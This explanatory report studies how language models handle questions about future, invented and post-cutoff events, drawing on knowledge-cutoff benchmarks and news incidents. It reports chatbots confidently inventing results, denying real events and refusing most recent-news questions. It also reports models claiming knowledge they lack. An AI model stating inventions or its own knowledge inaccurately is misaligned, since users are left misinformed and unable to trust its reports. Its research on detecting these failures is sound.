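# Questions about events that have not happened, and why language models answer them

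## What these questions are, and what a correct answer looks like

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about nearly everything, including events that have not happened. Asked "Who won the 2038 World Cup final?", a model may reply that the final has yet to take place, or it may reply that Brazil beat Germany 2–1 with a goal in the 113th minute. The Brazil reply is made up for this report, but models do give answers like it. Both kinds of reply can come in the same even tone, with no sign that the second is invented.

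The questioner uses wording that assumes the event happened. "Who won" presupposes a winner, so the easiest way to continue the conversation is to name one. If there was no winner, linguists call this a false presupposition. The trick is easier with football because the training text contains thousands of match reports, which supply plausible teams and scores, and the usual order for reporting them, even for a match that has not been played.

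Developers train a model by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and adjusting it towards the text that people actually wrote. The finished model writes its replies the same way, one token at a time, without looking anything up in its training text. *Language Models* (2023), a plain-language guide, notes that models depend heavily on that text but have no exact access to it. The text also stops at some date. Developers usually publish a date, called the stated cutoff, though a model's knowledge may thin out before or after it.

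The usual failure is hallucination, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". More exactly, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that has no support in the model's training data or in the documents it was given. Abstention means declining to give a factual answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer.

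Many chatbots can also search the web. The software around the model fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can draw on it when writing a reply (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation). A model without search has only what it learned in training.

### The first large collection

In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) built a dataset for questions nobody can answer, called Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ). They had found only 46 such questions in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and knew of only one other dataset devoted to them. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave each one a category with examples, and asked for a question and the reason its answer is unknown. Three workers then voted on the category and the reason. This produced 3,437 "unknown" questions, which the team matched with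 3,447 similar-sounding answerable ones from existing question sets.

| KUQ category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Future unknown | 659 (19.2%) | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
| Unsolved problem | 437 (12.7%) | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |
| Controversial | 676 (19.7%) | How do you describe happiness? |
| False assumption | 520 (15.1%) | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
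| Counterfactual | 568 (16.5%) | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? |
| Ambiguous | 577 (16.8%) | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |

The team scored each model by checking whether its replies contained, or closely resembled, a listed phrase such as "It is impossible to know" or "It is difficult to predict". They reported an F1 score, which combines how many of the unknown questions the model flagged with how many of its flags were right. GPT-4 scored 0.762, GPT-3.5 0.747 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 0.721. A program that answered "unknown" to everything would score about 0.67 on a set where half the questions are unknown, which is better than the Llama 2 models without chat training, which scored between 0.51 and 0.56. All these models are several generations old, and the scores pool all six categories, so they do not show how any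 model did on questions about the future. The scoring rule was also lenient, because a reply that contained a listed phrase and then invented an answer would still have counted as flagging the question.

Amayuelas and colleagues gave their workers and readers two sample questions for "future unknown", and both contain "will be". That wording shows the questions are about the future, even to a reader who doesn't know today's date. "Who won the 2038 World Cup final?" lacks that clue, and in KUQ's terms it falls into two categories, future unknown and false assumption. A question also stops being a future unknown once its answer can be known. One of the samples asks about the best stock of 2030, which will be an ordinary factual question by 2031.

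### Three kinds of event

The correct reply is that the 2038 final has not taken place and so has no winner. To give that reply, the model needs to know today's date, or at least have good reason to think that 2038 is still in the future. A model without a clock has to assume a date.

The question "Who chaired the 2017 Tromsø Summit on Desert Farming?" is about an invented past event. A good reply would be "I don't know of a summit by that name. Is the name right?" Invented events are like future ones in that there is nothing to report, so any detail a model gives about them is fabricated.

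A post-cutoff event is a real event that took place after a model's training data ends. One example is the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026. On the morning of the capture, WIRED reporters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and the search service Perplexity about it, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT, whose version had a stated cutoff of September 2024, began its reply with "That didn't happen". Without search, it could correctly have said that its information stops in September 2024 and that it could neither confirm nor rule out anything later. With search, the correct answer is to report the event. ChatGPT did this two days later, when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question and the system searched the web. The centre describes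 the test in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), published by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, distinguish questions whose answer a particular model doesn't know from questions that have no answer. A newer model may well be able to describe Maduro's capture from memory, but no model of any size can name the champion of 2038. Deng and colleagues also argue that a reply should explain why the question can't be answered, not just say that the answer is unknown. Their example is a question about which animal sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, where the useful reply is that the thing on top is a fruit. An explanation also helps with questions about events, because it tells the user whether to wait, check the name, or search.

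But the model often cannot determine the reason, as an example from Minecraft shows. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built questions about things added to the game after March 2025. One asks how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor, a real item that the game's wiki has covered since July 2025. The answer is 4. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8. Qwen3 32B, with step-by-step reasoning on and some older wiki passages to read, replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. Only Gemma 4 31B, also given older passages, replied correctly, stating that the passages did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item exists.

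Qwen's reply is an example of what Thakur and colleagues call premise denial, in which the model rejects as false something it merely cannot verify. This can look like caution. When the researchers checked their questions by hand, they removed 21 malformed ones, some of which mentioned items that do not exist in the game, such as steel. Qwen would have been right to say the same thing about steel horse armor, but it may have little basis for telling the two items apart.

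A little probability makes this clearer. Suppose a model has no record of some event. How strongly does that suggest that the event never took place? It depends on the ratio

P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen).

For a World Cup final in 2014, the top of the fraction is close to zero, because a model trained on the web could hardly have missed it. A missing record is then nearly proof that the match didn't happen. For a small summit in 2017, the top is larger, because plenty of real meetings leave little trace, so "I know of no such summit" is a safer answer than "there was none". For anything after the training data ends, the top and bottom are both about 1, so the ratio is too, and a missing record is no evidence either way.

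Even this calculation favors the model, because it assumes the model can tell whether it has a record of an event. The model only assigns some continuations a higher probability than others, and has no index to check. An outside observer cannot tell from the event's date alone either. *FutureBench* (2026) sorts its events into those before and after the cutoffs of the models it tests, but still checks, question by question, what each model can answer unaided.

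Thakur and colleagues tested 40 configurations of 27 models, running some models both with and without reasoning. On average, the configurations acknowledged the gap in their knowledge on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval, and on 56.4% when given five passages from the old copy of the wiki. The passages helped even though they did not contain the answer, presumably because a list of leather, iron, gold and diamond armor makes it clear that copper is missing. The confusion between "new" and "made up" probably carries over to questions about news, but the percentages should not be applied there, because the study covered one game and the prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge.

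### Harder cases

Organisers publish the date and venue of a final long before it is played, and a model trained on the announcement can truthfully repeat both. It should present them as plans, without stating a result. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, where they invented events for the years 2030 to 2035 to test how models take in new facts. When the venue of a scheduled tournament was already known, they kept it and invented the other details.

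On 13 February 2026, before the men's free skate at the Winter Olympics, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked several AI platforms who had won gold. By its account, two of them named Ilia Malinin, the overwhelming favourite. Malinin then fell twice and finished eighth, and Mikhail Shaidorov of Kazakhstan won. The correct answer changed from "nobody yet" in the morning to "Shaidorov" by night, so a test like this is hard to interpret unless the tester records the time as well as the date.

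Software can report a future event as past even when it is working from an accurate document. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes an automatic news summary from January 2025. The software had a BBC story about Littler winning his semi-final, but reported that he had won the world title when he had not yet played the final. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text, as the Littler summary did, and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data or with reality, as Brazil's victory in 2038 does.

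Cancelled and postponed events are harder, because the training data may contain a lot about them. A model whose data ends in January 2020 would have seen plenty of material on the Tokyo Olympics, including the planned opening date of 24 July 2020. If someone asked it in 2021 when the Games had opened, the obvious answer would be that date, which is wrong because the pandemic delayed the opening by a year. It would still be true to say that the Games "were due to open on 24 July 2020". Wimbledon 2020 was a real planned tournament and its date has passed, but it has no champion. The correct answer to "Who won Wimbledon in 2020?" is that nobody did, because the organisers cancelled it. That is a factual answer, so a model that knows it has no reason to abstain.

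When a user wants a prediction, "Who will win the 2038 World Cup?" is a fair question, and "Brazil, with a probability of perhaps 15%" is a fair reply. It may be a poor forecast, but it is not a hallucination, because it gives a probability and does not claim that the match has been played. There are now organised forecasting competitions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes entering FutureX, a benchmark with new questions every week, where entrants submit predictions and get the results about two weeks later. For another benchmark, ForecastBench, the same paper excludes every prediction completed after the deadline, since by then a system with search could have looked up the outcome.

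In a looser example, the blogger omgmog had five models predict the group-stage matches of the 2026 World Cup and give a confidence score for each pick. *How the five AIs actually did* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished top and had the lowest stated confidence of the five. A single tournament covered on a personal blog proves little about forecasting skill, but readers could clearly tell that the picks were predictions rather than results.

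The "forecast" label covers only the prediction. A forecast that gives Brazil a 15% chance "because their striker has recovered from injury" also makes a factual claim, and if there was no injury, that claim is a hallucination. A model can also omit the label and present a prediction as a result. In February 2024, htxt reported that a user had asked Gemini for the betting odds on that year's Super Bowl and received a final score of 34–28 to the San Francisco 49ers, though Kansas City won the game.

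Fiction works in much the same way. If a user asks for a short story about the 2038 final, the model has to invent a winner, and refusing would be the error. *Language Models* counts this flexibility among a model's greatest strengths for a creative writer. A question about an invented event can also have a specific correct answer, if a document supplies it. Zheng and colleagues used several methods to give Llama-3.1-8B the relevant facts about their fictional events, and it abstained on average 72.53% of the time. Abstaining is usually sensible when a question is about a typhoon or tournament in the 2030s, but here the model had been given the answer.

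The same sentence, "Brazil won the 2038 final", can be a hallucination, a line in a story or a correct reading of a supplied text, depending on how the reply presents it and what information the model had.

### Who asks, and what harm follows

Testers deliberately ask about events that have not happened. *HaluEval-Wild* (2024), a test built around queries from real users, includes requests about real-time events and future scenarios. A cleaner method is to change a single name. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives instructions for replacing the person, place, work or named event in a real question with a name of the same type from a fictional universe, leaving every other word unchanged. If a model answers both versions with equal confidence, it is responding to the rest of the wording and ignoring the name.

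Such a test can give a misleading score, depending on which answers the tester accepts as correct. Thakur and colleagues reran their analysis, counting answers that denied the question's premise as proper abstentions. The benefit of retrieval remained, but their findings about reasoning and newer models changed.

When a person wants false news copy, the invention is deliberate and the harm falls on whoever reads it. In June 2026, a YouTube channel livestreamed an invented World Cup opening ceremony, with elephants on the field. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, lists it as *AI-Generated Fake FIFA World Cup Opening Ceremony Deceives Over 1.4 Million Viewers*. The entry mentions no chatbot question behind the video. False text is easier to make, though, and chatbots can repeat it in their answers to other people. Another entry, *ChatGPT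 and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), describes a BBC journalist who wrote a blog post full of made-up facts, which both chatbots soon repeated as true.

People also fabricate material about real events. After Spain and Argentina played in the 2026 final, fact-checkers at European broadcasters dealt with fabricated player quotes and a doctored Wikipedia page, according to the EBU's *Dispatch*. A search about a real match can therefore return accounts of things that didn't happen in it.

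Most people who ask about an event that has not happened probably do so by mistake. They have misremembered a year, believed a rumour, or assumed that a match was over. If the model answers as though the event had happened, they come away with a false belief and may act on it. In July 2026, before Norway's match against Brazil had started, Coinbase, which runs a prediction market, sent users an AI-written alert saying that Norway had won 3–2. OECD's *Coinbase AI System Sends False World Cup Result Notification* (2026) raises the possibility of financial harm. No user had asked a question, but anyone betting on the match could have lost money by believing the alert.

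Denying an event that did happen also does damage. Perplexity told WIRED that there had been no invasion and that sensational claims about one "likely originate from misinformation". In effect, this told a user who was right that they had been fooled. CJR argues that such replies further distort an already muddled news environment. WIRED had called the errors expected behaviour for tools with a knowledge cutoff, but CJR calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise live search and the system failed to use it. CJR's argument is stronger, though two days of news coverage had also made the correct answer much easier to find by the time the Tow Center asked.

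*Language Models* describes two lawyers whom a federal judge fined in 2023. They blamed ChatGPT and said they "did not understand it was not a search engine". By 2026 ChatGPT worked as a search engine some of the time, and CJR complains that users cannot see what determines when it does.

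## Where a model's knowledge ends, and what the model says about it

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that anyone can download and run. Its model card, *gpt oss*, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. But when Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked the model for its cutoff as part of *LLMLagBench*, it answered September 2021. They also gave it a long quiz on dated news stories, and its score dropped starting with stories from September 2023.

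So one model has three different dates for the end of its knowledge, spread over almost three years. The stated cutoff is June 2024. The self-reported cutoff, which the model gives when asked directly, is September 2021. The measured boundary, after which accuracy on dated facts falls sharply, is September 2023. A tester can find a fourth date by asking about many individual facts from each month and checking whether each reply contains a claim to know the fact. The date when those claims taper off is the claim boundary, which may differ from the self-reported cutoff.

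These differences matter because a missing record is evidence against an event having happened only if the training data covers that year well. A model that places the end of its knowledge too late is liable to deny real events, and one that places it too early will decline questions it could have answered.

### Old pages and thin months

A stated cutoff usually gives the date of the newest material in the training data. How much of the material is that new is another matter. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, studied this without asking the models any questions. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the opening 512 tokens of every version. Their measure was perplexity:

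perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means more familiar text. The month with the lowest average perplexity was the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

Three early open models, Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, best predicted Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The data included that copy three times. RedPajama's developers included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data, and over 80% of the Wikipedia pages they found were versions from before 2023.

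The old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers draw on. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, many of them on other websites. The developers of RefinedWeb, another dataset, excluded wikipedia.org but still ended up with plenty of Wikipedia text. Developers also filter out duplicates, but the filters can miss two versions of an article that differ by a few edits. In one case, Cheng and colleagues found two copies that differed only in spacing.

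All these models are now of historical interest. An effective cutoff also shows which version of a text the model predicts best, which isn't quite the same as where its knowledge ends. A model whose effective cutoff for Wikipedia is mid-2019 could still know who won an election in 2022. But the imbalance probably matters for events near the end of the data, because pages that describe a tournament as upcoming may outnumber pages that give its result.

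Training data is also sparse for the last few months before a cutoff. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, but Anthropic called its knowledge "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, and training data that ends in July includes only the first few weeks of writing about anything that happened in June. The gap varies by model. In the April 2026 version of the page, both dates were January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, but they were five months apart for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

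A user who finds only one date may not know which kind it is. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists one date per model and describes each as the point up to which the company trained that model. But the page gives the reliable-knowledge date for Sonnet 4.6 and the later training-data date for Haiku 4.5. Stated dates can also change after release. In July 2025 Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge as reliable up to March 2025, but Pęzik and colleagues took its stated cutoff to be January when they compiled their table that autumn.

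### Measuring the boundary with news questions

The perplexity method needs a model's internal probabilities, which the companies behind most commercial chatbots don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to work from ordinary replies. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by topic within each day, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for every week. They rejected "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" because anyone with a calendar could answer it. A question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death was acceptable, since nobody could have known the answer in advance.

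Every model got the same instructions to give a short answer without comment, avoid speculating, and write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each reply with the reference answer and scored it 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for full agreement. In a separate pass, it flagged refusals and evasive replies. As a check, two people rated 500 of the questions. Their agreement with DeepSeek-V3 was 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

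The scores form a long, noisy row of 0s, 1s and 2s in date order. To find where the row changes level, the team used an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). For example, in the made-up row 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, the level drops after the fourth score.

The whole row averages 1. The usual way to measure the fit is to square each score's distance from the average and add up the results, which gives 6 here. If we cut the row after the fourth score, the two halves average 1.75 and 0.25. The squared distances from those averages add up to 1.5, so the cut improves the fit by 4.5.

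More cuts would improve it further, and with enough of them every score would sit in its own perfectly fitting stretch. To prevent this, the algorithm charges a fixed penalty for each cut and looks for the set of cuts that minimises

(sum of squared distances from each stretch's average) + penalty × (number of cuts).

With a penalty of 1, the cut in the middle is worth making. The best extra cut would improve the fit by only 0.25, so the algorithm stops. It doesn't need to know the number of cuts in advance, which is useful if a model's knowledge fades in steps. "Pruned" means that, to save time, the algorithm skips positions that can't belong to the best solution.

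The table shows five of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, with OpenAI's own date for GPT-OSS-120B (they list July 2024).

| Model | Measured breaks | Average score in each stretch, out of 2 | Refusals after the last break | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | about 1.7 before the first break | 77.0% | Nov 2024 | Oct or Nov 2023 |
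| Claude Sonnet 4 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 95.1% | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sep 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 32.2% | Jun 2024 | Sep 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46.1% | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Jan 2024 | 0.36, 0.14 | 12.6% | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 |

Grok-4, from xAI, behaves most like a model with a single clean cutoff. It answers well until late 2024, when its scores fall and its refusal rate rises from 6.5% to 77.0% within a few weeks of xAI's stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge declines in two steps. Its refusal rate is 28.7% before February 2023, 46.8% from then until December 2024, and 95.1% afterward.

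Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double breaks like this one come from training in stages. A developer might first train a model on text up to early 2023, then add a smaller amount of newer material. That may be right, but at least a dozen models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, have a break in February 2023. It would be odd if so many companies had ended a training stage in the same month. Something the models share could also explain the break, such as a change in the available web data, or questions that happen to get harder from that point on.

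Any of these breaks may also come before the end of the training data, because the test measures only how the model answers. If a developer has trained or instructed a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, its score will drop at that date even if its training data includes later material. The team recorded refusals partly for this reason.

The questions all come from eleven British and American news sites, about a third of them from The Independent, so the boundary for Polish or Indian news could be somewhere else. A boundary also appears only if the model can answer some of the questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 across the whole five years, and PELT found no break.

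### Where self-reported dates come from

Most web text doesn't indicate when a model's training data stops. The developer has to supply the date, either in later training or in the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a reply about GPT-4o mini that is written as if from the company. The reply says that OpenAI adds a sentence with the cutoff to that model's system prompt, and that without it the model doesn't know its cutoff and makes more mistakes about the past year.

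If the date in the prompt is wrong, the self-report will probably be wrong too. In a 2026 thread on the same forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt, and would not confirm later facts. Another user had got news from as late as June 2025 from the model without web search. OpenAI had not confirmed these reports. If they are accurate, a test like LLMLagBench might well have found a boundary in June 2024 that came from one line of the system prompt.

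The four Llama models that Pęzik and colleagues tested all gave Meta's stated cutoff exactly, which suggests that Meta gives them the date somewhere. Their accuracy fell three to nine months before those dates. Most other models gave a date well before their last measured break. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o mini, OpenChat 3.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite all gave September or October 2021. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-120B may have been trained to be very cautious on the subject, or may simply be bad at assessing itself. September 2021 was also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and many chatbot replies quoting it have since appeared on the web. The models could be imitating those replies, though nobody has shown this.

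### What happens after the boundary

All five models in the table were allowed to write "I don't know", but some did so much more often than others. After its last break, Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 19 questions in 20, while Gemma 3 4B refused about one in eight. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are not in the table, both reached a refusal rate of 99%.

Pęzik and colleagues suspect that small models are more prone to hallucinate about recent events. Their results for the two Gemma models fit that idea, but their other results fit it less well. Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of questions after its break, far more than GPT-OSS-120B, which has fifteen times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). How a developer trains a model to respond seems to matter at least as much as the model's size. Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly every question about 2025 and attempted only 15,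 all wrongly. PLLuM-24B, which its developers made by training Mistral Small 3.2 further, attempted questions from after its cutoff. Of 252 such questions, it got full marks on 20 and zero on about four in five.

The published figures for GPT-OSS-120B show that at least 58% of its replies were neither refusals nor fully correct answers. Its average score after September 2023 was 0.19 out of 2. Since a fully correct answer scores 2, at most 9.5% of the answers can have been fully correct. The model refused 32.2% of the questions, so refusals and fully correct answers together make up at most 41.7% of the total, even if no answer counted as both.

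Some of those replies could have been half right. But by the same reasoning, at most 19% of answers scored 1 or more, so at least 48% were not refusals and scored zero.

The same calculation for the period before the boundary, with an average score of 0.72 and refusals at 5.9%, shows that at least 58% of those replies were also neither refusals nor fully correct. GPT-OSS-120B was a poor source on news even for the years it had covered. However, the minimum share of replies that scored zero without being refusals rises from 22% before the boundary to 48% after it. The true shares could be a good deal higher.

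None of this shows how much the model made up. Suppose the question is when the boxer George Foreman died, and the answer is 21 March 2025. A model that gives another date has invented a fact. A model that replies "George Foreman is still alive" is also wrong, but it's repeating something that was true when its training data ended. Pęzik and colleagues mention this case because the grader might give such a reply a high score. A model might also deny that the event took place. The published scores don't separate these errors. The instruction to give only the answer also left no room for caveats the model might normally add. Since every question was about a real event, the test can't show how often GPT-OSS-120B would describe an invented one.

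### Claims to know, fact by fact

LLMLagBench records whether a model answers, but a model can also answer and label its answer a guess. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (October 30, 2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues built FinDendro, a test that measures both the answer and the model's claim about whether it is guessing. They were interested in finance, where analysts often test a model's forecasting by asking it to "predict" past months. Such a test is worthless if the model learned the outcomes in training.

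FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. They cover monthly economic figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, month-end share prices for 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. One question asks for the inflation rate in June 2023, with 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% as the choices. In the plain version, the model picks a figure. In the paired version, each figure appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess. The model's choice therefore shows both its answer and whether it claims to know the value.

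Some of these facts are easy to get right without knowing them. For 47% of the numerical questions, the option closest to the previous month's value is correct, so Qian and colleagues left those out when they measured knowledge. They also gave equal weight to rises, cuts and no change, because the Federal Reserve left rates alone in 78% of months. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts.

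| Model | Correct on the 1,340 facts | Claims to know, all 2,226 facts | Correct where it claims to know | Correct where it says it doesn't | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

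GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but reported knowing only 38%. These percentages come from different sets of facts, so the gap between them is approximate. A cleaner comparison uses only those of the 1,340 facts that date from up to GPT-5's measured knowledge boundary. GPT-5 reported not knowing 46% of these, but answered three quarters of that 46% correctly.

Qian and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 doesn't recognise much of what it knows. That's a serious problem for their purpose, since a researcher who kept only the facts GPT-5 disclaimed would still be testing it on many outcomes from its training data. But GPT-5 may just be cautious. The test offers only "know" and "do not know", and a model that is 70% sure has to pick one of them. When GPT-5 answered "know", it was right 95% of the time, as one would expect if it reserved that answer for near-certainty. Picking the right figure out of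 four is also easier than producing it unaided. This kind of caution is fairly harmless for someone asking about a recent event. GPT-5 answered "do not know" for nearly every fact after its boundary.

The other three models kept claiming knowledge after their accuracy had fallen. Qian and colleagues defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. They counted its claims as ending when the rate of claims fell below half its 2015–2020 level. By these rules, Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters too long, from mid-2021 to early 2023. It claimed to know 22% of the facts from after the end of its knowledge, when its accuracy was no better than guessing.

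GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claim too little overall but too much after their boundaries. An invented example shows how a model can do both. Suppose the test covers 20 quarters. The model answers 60% of questions correctly for the first 16, then drops to chance, which is 27%. It claims to know 30% of the facts for the first 18 quarters and none after that. Over the whole test, it answers 53% correctly and claims to know only 27%, so it claims too little on average. But in quarters 17 and 18, it still claims to know 30% of the facts, although its answers are no better than chance.

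Whether a model claims to know a fact depends on the type of fact and its date as well as on whether the model has the answer. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know the price only 5% of the time, perhaps because people rarely claim to remember a closing price to the cent. Qian and colleagues argue that a model stops claiming knowledge around the date it takes to be its cutoff, whether or not its knowledge lasts that long. Llama 3.3 70B gave December 2023 as its cutoff, and it stopped claiming knowledge much closer to that date than to mid-2021.

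The size of the overrun depends on the thresholds used. When Qian and colleagues lowered them, Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six. GPT-4o claimed to know only about 3% of the facts after its boundary. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, overclaimed the most. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts but answered 36% and 37% correctly, and their claims continued until 2024.

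Llama 3.3 70B had very different results in the two studies. Its accuracy on news questions dropped in two steps, in February and September 2023, while its knowledge of financial facts ended in the second quarter of 2021. GPT-4o's boundary was also earlier for financial facts, by about half a year. The studies used different rules for finding a boundary, which may explain some of the difference. But a big news story also appears on thousands of pages, far more than a monthly exchange rate does. A model could answer questions about the news of 2022 quite well and get almost none of that year's figures right. If its claims about its own knowledge are based on a general sense of which years it covers, they will include those figures too.

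Qian and colleagues also tested whether telling a model that the date is earlier would stop it from using what it had learned about later events. To a version of the paired question that asks for a prediction, they added an instruction to assume that the date was the last day of the month before. The rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. The rate fell from 63% to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o, also with almost no change in accuracy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 37% to 46%.

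The drop in claims for the first three models may just mean that they followed the instruction. Someone playing the part of a person in May 2023 ought to say that June's inflation rate isn't known yet. But the instruction did not stop GPT-5 from using the answer. Asked to recall Intel's closing share price for January 2021, it said it didn't know and guessed $55.51, which was correct. Told that the date was 31 December 2020, it again said it didn't know the outcome, and predicted $55.51.

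## What date the model takes it to be

A language model has no clock, because its parameters stay fixed after training. The date it takes to be today, its assumed present, can come only from its training data, from text that software places before the conversation, or from the conversation itself, as when Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 that the date was 31 December 2020.

Training data alone suggests a date that is too early. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B 14 months after its stated cutoff, so if the model assumed the current date was its cutoff, it was more than a year behind at release. A better guess would allow for the usual delay before release and the time a model stays in use. Suppose a developer releases a model eight months after its cutoff, and people use it evenly over the next 18 months. The average question then arrives 8 + 9 = 17 months after the cutoff, though individual questions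 could arrive anywhere from 8 to 26 months after it. A conversation may narrow this range if the user mentions last week's election or pastes in a dated email.

To see what the date changes, suppose someone asks a model without search, whose training data ends in June 2025, "Who won the men's figure skating at the 2026 Winter Olympics?" The Games took place in February 2026.

| Assumed present | Reply that fits it | If it is really December 2025 | If it is really December 2026 |
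|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "The Games are in February, so nobody has won yet." | Correct | Denies a real event |
| December 2026 | "The Games are over, but my information ends before them." | Treats a future event as past | Correct |

The model has the same information in all four cases, and only the dates differ.

A model that assumes the year is 2024 and one that assumes it is 2026 will both correctly place the 2038 World Cup final in the future, so a question about that final can't reveal a two-year error in the assumed date. The error shows up only in questions about events that fall between the assumed date and the real one.

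### The date line in the prompt

Many developers supply the date automatically. An open model usually comes with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into a single text for the model to continue. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, inspected the templates of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, SmolLM3 3B, Granite 3.3 8B, Mistral Small 24B and GPT-OSS-20B. All six write a date into the system prompt, right after a line about the model's cutoff.

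Five of the templates take the date from the computer's clock, but the one for Llama 3.1 prints 26 July 2024 unless other software gives it a different date. Granite and Mistral have the date in a default system prompt, so a developer who replaces that prompt, even just to add a few instructions about tone, could remove the only date the model had.

Zahran and colleagues tested what happens when only the date changes. They took 96 questions from each of four standard tests, covering exam knowledge, school maths, programming and following precise instructions. They set the models to always choose the most probable next token, so a rerun with the same date produced the same text. They compared nine dates from 2024 to 2026 in all 36 possible pairs.

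In the median combination of model and test, 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong when the date changed. Overall accuracy moved by only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once did.

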